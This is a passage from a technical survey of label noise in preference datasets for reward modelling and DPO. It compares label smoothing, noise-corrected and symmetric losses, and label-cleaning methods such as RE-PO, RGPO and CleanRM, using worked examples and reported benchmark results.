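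| Margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | −1.32 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.60 | −2.67 |

The smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The corrected loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

The correction makes sense only across many labels. Suppose raters who made no errors would always choose response A over B, and let m be A's margin. A correct label then contributes ℓ(m) − m/3, and a flipped one contributes ℓ(−m) + m/3, which equals ℓ(m) + 4m/3. With 20% flips, the bonus and the charge cancel on average:

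$$0.8\left(\ell(m)-\tfrac{1}{3}m\right)+0.2\left(\ell(m)+\tfrac{4}{3}m\right)=\ell(m)$$

For Bradley-Terry raters with 20% of their choices flipped, a reward model with unlimited data would learn these margins:

| True margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |

All three losses put the better response first on any one pair, but they can produce different rankings because a reward model has to fit many pairs with one score per response. In the earlier example with a 25% flip rate, a response with a reward of 5 scored below one with a reward of 4, because raters had compared the first response only with a poor one. A corrected loss restores the scores of 5 and 4. Smoothing at the same rate gives 0.50 and 0.77, so the order stays wrong.

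### Smoothing as flips without the randomness

Smoothing with a given ε has the same average loss as flipping a share ε of the labels at random, but without the randomness that real flips add. Flipping a label changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the margin by exactly 1, so random flips at a rate of 20% add a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to each label's gradient. After 20% flips, 10,000 clean labels are only about as informative as 3,600, whereas smoothing them loses no information.

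Smoothing also limits confidence when the network memorizes individual labels. At ε = 0.2, the margin that minimizes the loss on any single label is 1.39, whether or not the label is correct.

If noise helps by regularizing, smoothing should give the same benefit more easily. For example, smoothing at ε = 0.3 should reproduce the better calibration that Shen and colleagues got by reversing 30% of the labels. But smoothing can't replace the information in real disagreement, because it softens every target equally, whether raters found the pair easy or hard.

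Smoothing looks like an odd remedy for noise, since it adds the average effect of more flips to data that already has too many. Image classification researchers debated this before preference data became a concern. Lukasik and colleagues (2020) acknowledged the problem in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* but found that smoothing was competitive with loss correction on noisy labels. Wei and colleagues replied in *To Smooth or Not?* that smoothing loses its advantage at high noise rates, where negative smoothing works better.

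Negative smoothing moves the target away from 0.5. The corrected loss is an example, with targets of 1.33 for the chosen response and −0.33 for the other at ε = 0.2. The two findings are compatible if smoothing mainly prevents memorization and correction mainly removes bias. Which helps more would then depend on whether memorization or bias is the worse problem in the data.

### The transition matrix and two ways to use it

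Corrections for label noise usually start from a transition matrix, the table of probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label. A task with ten classes needs 100 entries, but a comparison needs only four:

| | Recorded: A better | Recorded: B better |
|---|---|---|
| True: A better | 1 − ε₀ | ε₀ |
| True: B better | ε₁ | 1 − ε₁ |

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses this two-rate version. If error-free raters would choose A with probability p, the records show A winning with probability (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p). With p = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.3, the recorded probability is 84%.

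Preference data can often be described with a single error rate, because A and B are only positions on a screen. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that if the responses are shown in random order and errors depend only on position, training a reward model on data with two different error rates is the same problem as training it on data with their average rate.

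The assumption of uniform flips doesn't hold for one of the paper's own examples, an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's response deserves to win 40% of the time, and raters reverse 40% of the choices that go against it but none of those in its favor. It then wins 64% of the recorded comparisons, with an average flip rate of 24%. Correcting for uniform flips at that rate raises its estimated win rate to 77%, further from the true 40%. Shuffling the order of the responses doesn't help either, because the bias depends on which model wrote the response, not its position.

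Backward correction, from work by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013, applies the inverse of the transition matrix to the losses. With equal flip rates, it gives the corrected loss above. Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues described for neural networks in 2017, instead puts the flip rate inside the likelihood:

$$-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

Here σ(m) is the model's prediction of the true preference, and the expression in brackets is its prediction of the recorded label. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which gives the same formula with a flip rate of 5%.

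With unlimited data and the right flip rate, both corrections recover the true margins. But the backward loss on a single label has no lower bound, so a network that memorizes can keep lowering it by becoming more confident in wrong labels. The forward loss at ε = 0.2 always stays between −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so extreme margins lower it only slightly, which limits the harm a wrong label can do.

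Neither correction recovers the information lost to flipped labels. Under the backward correction, reversing a label changes the loss gradient with respect to the margin by 1/(1 − 2ε), compared with 1 under the ordinary loss. This multiplies the gradient's variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor by which noise multiplies the number of labels needed.

A wrong estimate of the flip rate also matters more for correction than for smoothing. Both corrections effectively turn a recorded win rate q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose raters flip 10% of choices, but the developer assumes 20%. A response that should win 90% of the time is then corrected to 103%, which no finite margin can fit. One that should win 80% of the time wins 74% in the records and is corrected to 90%, which raises its margin from 1.4 to 2.2. Too much smoothing shrinks the margin but keeps the better response ahead on that pair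 as long as ε is below one half.

Developers could easily overcorrect for noise in preference data. Flip rates derived from rater agreement, such as 25% for HH-RLHF, include guesses on close pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for those guesses, so correcting for the full 25% would account for them twice.

Qu and colleagues change the weight of each label instead of subtracting a loss. With a flip rate of 20%, votes for a response that should win 90% of the time need 3.2 times the weight of votes against it. For a response that should win 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2. The right weights depend on the true win rate, which is unknown, so a small network learns them. It is trained on whether the language model keeps its preferences when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. Qu and colleagues report larger improvements at medium and high rates of random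 flips. However, a consistent preference for longer answers would pass the translation test, so the method may not help with systematic errors.

### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Symmetric losses avoid estimating the flip rate altogether. For these losses, ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K at every margin, so flipping a share ε of the labels gives an average loss of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

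A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin m. For a symmetric loss, flipping labels at a uniform rate below 50% shrinks the expected loss and shifts it by a constant, but doesn't move its minimum. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric with K = 1. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, since the sum is 1.39 at a margin of zero and 4.04 at a margin of 4.

The next table shows how strongly one label changes a margin of 4 in favor of the better response. A positive number means the label widens the margin. Losses that need a rate use ε = 0.2.

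| Loss | Label that agrees | Label that contradicts | Average with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.18 |
| Smoothed | −0.18 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| Backward correction | +0.35 | −1.32 | +0.02 |
| Forward correction | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.001 |
| Sigmoid | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Under the sigmoid loss, labels that agree with the model's preference and labels that contradict it produce equally large gradients, so a few wrong labels can't outweigh many correct ones. But a model that is confident and wrong learns almost nothing from correct labels. Dr.DPO has a similar weakness, and it did worse than plain DPO when Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels based on response length.

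Reward models trained with symmetric losses are also uncalibrated. If a response wins with probability p, the average sigmoid loss at margin m is p − (2p − 1)σ(m). This falls as the margin grows whenever p is above one half, so the best margin is infinite whether the response wins 51% or 99% of the time. The model learns which response is better but discards the information that inconsistent choices contain about how much better it is.

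Nishimori and colleagues argue that ranking responses correctly is enough. They prove that if the learned scores put all responses in the right order, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the model it started from. This guarantee is modest because any improvement satisfies it, and a policy trained on accurate margins could still do much better. The proof that symmetric losses produce correctly ordered scores also assumes unlimited data.

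Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses by training small networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the higher digit usually won. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 73.9% with the logistic loss, but only from 91.2% to 85.6% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. But the networks made 100 passes over the data, so they had many chances to memorize the flipped labels. Wu trained an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF for a single pass, and swapping 20% of the labels lowered its score by only 2.5 points. The sigmoid loss may have a much smaller advantage in that setting.

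Symmetry isn't sufficient by itself, either. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is symmetric, but it reached only 77.7% accuracy with no flips.

### Preference versions and a confusion of names

Most tests of these losses on language models use DPO, whose margin is β times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Putting this margin into each loss gives a version for preferences:

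| Loss | Preference version | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Conservative DPO (cDPO) | Lowers it |
| Backward correction | Robust DPO (rDPO) | Raises it |
| Symmetric loss | SymPO | Doesn't estimate it |

Conservative DPO comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, robust DPO from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, and SymPO from Nishimori and colleagues.

Researchers use the name "robust DPO" inconsistently, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the loss with a minus sign between its two terms and division by 1 − 2ε. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints it with a plus sign and no division, which is label smoothing. Cho, Kim and Kim also describe robust DPO as label smoothing. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, list an "rDPO" among their baselines, but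 the paper they cite for it is a different one, about separating length from quality.

Nishimori and colleagues' appendix also misprints the formula for conservative DPO, swapping the two weights. At ε = 0, the printed formula would train the model on reversed labels, but the method matched plain DPO when there were no flips, so the experiments can't have used it. The formula for robust DPO has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make it label smoothing multiplied by a constant. This may be another misprint, but it leaves some doubt about whether their comparison tested the correction.

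### Results with injected flips

To compare the losses under label noise, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF, which people labeled, or UltraFeedback, which AI labeled. They flipped labels at random and set the noise rate in conservative and robust DPO to the exact flip rate. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's response was more helpful than a reference response. ROPO's loss mixes the sigmoid and logistic losses, with 14 times as much weight on the sigmoid.

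| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

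With no flips, the first three losses are identical, so the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between them are due to chance. With flips, neither smoothing nor correction beat plain DPO by more than 0.2 points, and smoothing was usually about a point worse.

This fits the theory that random flips mostly shrink the margins without changing the order. A correction restores the margins' size but not the lost information. The model also made only one pass over the data, so it did little memorizing that smoothing could prevent.

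The sigmoid loss did better throughout, but more than half of its lead at 40% flips was already there with the original labels (1.3 of 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 of 5.2 on UltraFeedback). Resisting injected flips therefore can't explain all of its advantage. The rest might come from resisting errors in the original labels, or just from suiting the training settings, since every method used the same learning rate and β although the losses differ in scale. The averages cover ten random seeds for generating responses, not ten training runs, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary between trained models.

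Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO a noise rate that counts only the labels they flipped themselves. Even a perfect correction would therefore leave all the errors in the original labels.

Robust methods may recover only part of the performance lost to label noise on other models too. Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% of UltraFeedback's labels and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no copy of the original model. The flips lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.1% to 25.1%. With the same flips, Dr.DPO reached 27.4%. Their own method reached 27.8%, down from 35.7% without flips.

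### Smoothing reward models, with and without flips

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares ordinary and smoothed Bradley-Terry reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. It also introduces another model, BNRM. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of features by a list of weights, and any of these can be positive or negative. In BNRM, the features and weights must be non-negative, most are pushed toward zero, and each has a range of likely values instead of a single fixed one. The researchers hope this will leave little weight on shortcuts such as length.

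The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two small base models, with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped at random:

| Base model and pairs | Ordinary | Smoothed | BNRM | Ordinary, 25% flips | Smoothed, 25% flips | BNRM, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 61.1 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
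| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 67.5 | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Smoothing raised the score in six of the eight comparisons, but the gains were erratic. The largest was 7.2 points, and about three quarters of it came from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 53.0% to 74.6%. On held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, smoothing made almost no difference when the labels were unaltered, with changes between −0.6 and +0.2 points. If smoothing helps, it seems to help more on unfamiliar data than on data like the training set.

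BNRM beat the ordinary model in every row, by 2 to 8 points with the original labels and by 3 to 13 points when some labels were flipped. The researchers trained it at five times the learning rate of the ordinary models, which may account for some of the gap. Still, BNRM appears to rely less on shortcuts. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model.

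The researchers also used best-of-n with up to 405 responses per prompt. The ordinary model gave its selections the highest proxy scores, but they had the lowest gold reward. BNRM's selections had the highest gold reward. However, the gold model and the proxies were all trained on Unified-Feedback, so the test wouldn't expose biases they shared.

### Unaltered preference labels

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO when Cho, Ahn and Yun trained three models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. They tested each model on seven sets of prompts, and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, beat plain DPO more than half of the time in only 3 of the 21 cases. Its win rate averaged 46%, compared with 57% for ROPO, which can also filter out suspicious pairs. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, whose errors are probably more systematic than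 random, so the result may not carry over to human labels.

The strongest gains on unaltered human labels come from smoothing that differs from pair to pair. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the researchers again measured preference strength by the average margin of ten reward models, μ. They then trained a new model with σ(μ) as the target for each pair. Three examples from HH-RLHF show how the targets vary:

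| Rater's choice | Average margin | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a tough one" over detailed advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.3% |
| One question about the user's running plans over another | 0.003 | 50% |
| Refusing to give a singer's home address over giving one | 9.16 | 99.99% |

The loss on each pair is lowest when the new model's margin equals μ, the average margin of the ten older models, so the new model in effect learns to imitate that average. The target can fall below one half, which never happens in ordinary smoothing, and a target near zero amounts to reversing the rater's label.

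Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train Llama-2-7B, now an old model, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the resulting models with one trained using ordinary reward modeling. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest were ties. The method in the second row does not change the labels but uses larger margins where μ is larger.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
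|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the most suspicious labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Ask for larger margins | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

On harmlessness, reversing suspicious labels did nearly as well as adaptive smoothing. On summaries, where Wang and colleagues expected fewer wrong labels, requiring larger margins did as well. The gains seem to come from knowing which labels to distrust and which to trust more, since lower confidence in general doesn't explain them. On helpfulness, 24 wins against 16 losses could easily be due to chance.

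The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the denoised ones on the validation set with its original labels, but not after GPT-4 relabeled the set. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. If they are right, a developer who chooses between these losses by accuracy on the original human labels could pick the wrong one.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the model trained with adaptive smoothing won 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, but its responses were also 14% longer. GPT-4's bias toward longer responses could account for part of that lead.

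## Estimating which labels are wrong

Noise-corrected losses need a flip rate, and developers need to know which labels are wrong to remove or reweight them. Preference datasets rarely record either, so developers have to infer them, which requires further assumptions when each pair has only one label.

### Two explanations for the same data

If a developer shuffles the order of the responses and errors depend only on position, the transition matrix reduces to one number, the flip rate ε. That number is still hard to estimate. Suppose 10,000 pairs have one label each, and 7,500 of the labels favor the better response. Perhaps the raters always know which response is better but click the wrong one a quarter of the time. Or perhaps they never misclick, but every pair is close, with a margin of 1.1, so Bradley-Terry raters choose the better response 75% of the time. The records look the same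 in both cases. Many combinations in between also fit, because the recorded win rate q depends on both the flip rate and p, the win rate without flips:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

| Flip rate | Win rate without flips | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 100% | Infinite |

A noise-corrected loss would leave the margin at 1.1 if the developer assumed that no labels were flipped, and would push it toward infinity if the developer assumed that 25% were.

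Comparing the same responses in several combinations would help estimate a uniform flip rate, because uniform flips make the margin between responses A and C differ from the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C. But responses in real datasets rarely appear in more than a few comparisons. Estimation is harder if every item has its own flip rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that such rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone.

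### What can tell them apart

In some pairs, one response is known to be correct and the other wrong, such as two answers to an addition problem. Researchers call these pairs anchor points. If raters choose the wrong response on 100 of 1,000 anchor points, the flip rate is about 10%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. But raters who skim may still get easy pairs right, so the flip rate on harder pairs could be higher.

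Repeated ratings show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose again that 75% of labels favor the better response. If that rate is the same for every pair, two raters agree 62.5% of the time. If raters always choose the better response on half of the pairs and guess on the rest, they agree 75% of the time. But repeated ratings can't distinguish misclicks from close pairs in the original example, because each pair's votes would split about 75 to 25 in either case.

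Repeated ratings are also expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that measuring one pair's win rate to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 ratings if the true rate is between 30% and 70%, depending on that rate and on whether the developer wants 75% or 95% confidence. A cheaper option is to treat ratings of similar items as repeated ratings of one item, which assumes that the items have the same true label.

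Developers can also use records of who gave each label to find raters who tend to disagree with others, or pay for a small set of carefully checked labels. Recent methods combine this information with a model's own predictions.

### RE-PO: asking the model which labels are correct

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating whether each label is correct and updating a model to fit those estimates. The method assumes that every pair has a true preference and that each rater reports the opposite at a fixed rate.

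In the expectation step, the method combines the rater's flip rate with p, the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice. The probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,(1-\varepsilon)}{p\,(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, this gives:

| Model's probability for the rater's choice | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
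| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |

In the maximization step, the model trains on w, the estimated probability that a label is correct, as its target, and each rater's new flip rate is the average of 1 − w over that rater's labels. Early in training, when the model gives every choice a probability near 50%, this amounts to ordinary label smoothing. Later, a label with w below one half pushes the model toward the response the rater rejected.

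In one example, the prompt was to reply with only a number from 1 to 14. The chosen response gave the right number but then invented and answered more questions, some of them wrongly. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. The method estimated a 4% probability that this label was correct.

The procedure doesn't remove the basic ambiguity. In the example with a 75% recorded win rate, every row of the table is a stable solution, so a model that starts with a win rate of 81% and a flip rate of 10% will keep both estimates even if the true flip rate is zero. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rate converges to the true one if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but a developer with such a model would hardly need the labels.

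Their results on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 human raters, fit this concern. They tried starting values from 80% to 99% for rater reliability (1 − ε). Higher starting values moved most of the final estimates closer to 100%, but a group of raters had much lower estimates each time. The data seem to show which raters are less reliable than others, but not how reliable raters are overall.

The researchers tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipping some at random. The estimates closely tracked the true reliability, but random flips are easier to detect than errors that follow a pattern.

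The main experiments trained language models directly, without a separate reward model, on data that didn't identify raters. The method therefore treated all labels as coming from one person. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four training losses:

| Base model and loss | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
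| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons and beat label smoothing in six of eight. On MultiPref, it raised DPO's win rate by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. Robust DPO, which corrects for a single flip rate across all labels, scored 28.1 and 37.3, below plain DPO on both models.

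The largest gain, 7 points for Mistral with DPO, depends on the starting flip rate. Cao and colleagues started at 10%. When the starting rate was 1%, 25% or 45%, the win rate was about 31%, so more than half of the gain disappeared.

### RGPO: weighting raters by reliability

When several people have rated each pair, developers can estimate raters' reliability by comparing them with each other instead of with a model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. For each rater, RGPO estimates how often they answer "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true answer. It first infers the most likely answers from the votes and measures how well each rater matches them. It then uses those measurements to infer the answers again, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

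A reliable rater can outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the 90% rater chooses response A and the others choose B, the odds in favor of A are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would choose B.

RGPO then drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree. In the version with the simplest scaling, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5, so contested pairs still count more than half as much as unanimous ones.

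Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two base models and three training losses. It beat training on a simple vote in all 12 combinations on AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted win rate, and in 10 on Arena-Hard. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 20 points on Arena-Hard, but the largest came from a SimPO run that had gone badly wrong. Even after the gain, that model scored lower on Arena-Hard than before any preference training.

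Much of RGPO's benefit may come from removing pairs. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, and RGPO discarded all of them. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref after removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of RGPO's improvement to 46.6. On AlpacaEval 2, removing these pairs gave only about a fifth of RGPO's gain in length-adjusted win rate.

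Most of the MultiPref raters with very low reliability scores had labeled few pairs, so their scores may reflect a lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for the rater. One position may contain ratings from many people.

RGPO measures a rater's reliability by how much they agree with other raters. If most raters favor long answers, a careful rater who doesn't will get a low score, and the inferred preferences will favor length even more than the raw votes did. Huang and colleagues say the inferred preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the model still trains on one preference per pair.

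### CleanRM: calibrating on a few clean labels

Pan and colleagues supplement the noisy labels with a small set of clean ones. Their method, CleanRM, scores single responses rather than pairs, so each response has a label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). It estimates two flip rates for every response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a 0, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one gets a 1.

A small network starts by guessing both rates for each response. The method then uses them to undo the expected effect of the noise on the recorded label r:

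$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

If μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. These corrected values average 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

Next, CleanRM compares the recovered labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The difference between two responses is larger if their texts differ or their labels disagree. The network adjusts its flip rates to lower the total, so that noisy labels, once recovered, resemble clean labels on similar text. Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model with a loss that uses the estimated rates to correct for noise.

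Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates approach the true ones if the recovered labels match the clean ones in every region of text, the two rates add up to less than 1, and both good and bad responses occur among similar texts. A small clean set may not meet these conditions for unusual prompts.

For the experiments, they kept 5% of each training set clean and flipped some of the remaining labels, with probabilities that depended on another model's predictions. They compared CleanRM with 20 other denoising methods. The table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each model explained (R²), where a negative number means it did worse than always predicting the average:

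| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Individual flip rates account for most of CleanRM's advantage over ordinary training. Its advantage over the best alternatives is smaller. SelectiveRM came close to TrainRef without using any clean labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 for safety on HarmBench when trained against the ordinary reward model, 0.75 with TrainRef's and 0.79 with CleanRM's.

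The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels added. "Clean" also meant only that nobody had flipped the labels on purpose. If the people who check the clean set share the other raters' preference for longer responses, CleanRM will treat that preference as correct. Expert checkers may avoid some shared biases, but the three psychiatrists who rated mental health responses often disagreed.

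Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. Pairs might be easier in one respect, because shuffling the order of the responses means estimating one flip rate per pair instead of two.

### Whether 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors, to estimate the noise in two existing datasets. The estimates are 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which is built from Reddit comments. Cleanlab typically flags a label when a classifier that wasn't trained on that label confidently predicts a different one. The paper doesn't describe the classifier it used for these figures.

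The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so the researchers probably labeled every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, then checked each response separately. This method would flag many labels as wrong even if raters made no errors, because a rater may reject a good response in favor of a better one.

Suppose half of all responses are good, half are bad, and raters never make a mistake. If the quality of one response in a pair is independent of the other's, half of the pairs contain two good responses or two bad ones, but the dataset marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A classifier that judged every response correctly would contradict one of the two labels in each of these pairs, and so contradict 25% of all labels. If responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, the share could approach 50%.

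The 39% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels. Yet the model Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF matched 72.6%. Either many flagged labels are correct, or many errors follow a pattern a model can learn.

Honest disagreement can raise the number of flagged labels. If 70% of people prefer a friendly tone and 30% a formal one, a classifier that learns the majority's taste may flag the minority's labels. A low number of flags doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. Cleanlab flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, but an AI judge that always favored longer answers would also lead to few flags, because its labels would be predictable.

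SelectiveRM, the method the paper introduces, also uses Cleanlab's estimate in training, to decide how much data to ignore. It uses optimal transport to match labels to the model's predictions for similar texts, but leaves the share that fits worst unmatched. On HH-RLHF, that share would be 39%.

With 20% of the labels flipped in cleaner datasets, SelectiveRM cut the average squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.089 to 0.057). It worked best when the share of labels it ignored was close to the true flip rate. The method assumes that similar texts should get similar scores, which can fail when a small difference matters, as with two medical answers that are identical except for the dose. According to the paper, the method could also fail if the noise resembles the patterns in correct labels.

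### Removing, reversing or rerating

Developers can also skip the statistical model and act directly on suspicious labels. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 2,000 labels, of which 1,200 really are wrong. If the remaining errors are roughly random, the options compare as follows:

| Action on flagged labels | Labels left | Share wrong | Equivalent number of clean labels |
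|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Remove them | 8,000 | 10% | 5,100 |
| Reverse them | 10,000 | 16% | 4,600 |
| Replace them with ratings that are 90% accurate | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 |

Reversing flagged labels is better than removing them if the filter is accurate enough. If 1,800 of the flagged labels were wrong, reversing all the flagged labels would leave the equivalent of about 8,500 clean labels, compared with about 7,200 if they were removed. This may be why reversing labels helped in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, where most of the reversed labels were probably wrong. Rerating costs more, but it's the only option that adds new human judgments.

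Lin and colleagues tested a simpler filter on HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on all the data, removed the pairs with the smallest margins in either direction, and trained a new reward model on the rest. GPT-4 then judged how often the resulting language models, now old, beat the responses that people had chosen:

| Base model | All data | Best share kept by margin | Best random share |
|---|---|---|---|
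| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 68.8% |

The best shares ranged from 40% to 60% of the data. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best of several shares after seeing the results.

The filter removes close pairs rather than wrong labels, so it keeps a pair even if the model strongly disagrees with the rater. GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. It matched the human label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. Its judgments were also split more often on the small-margin pairs.

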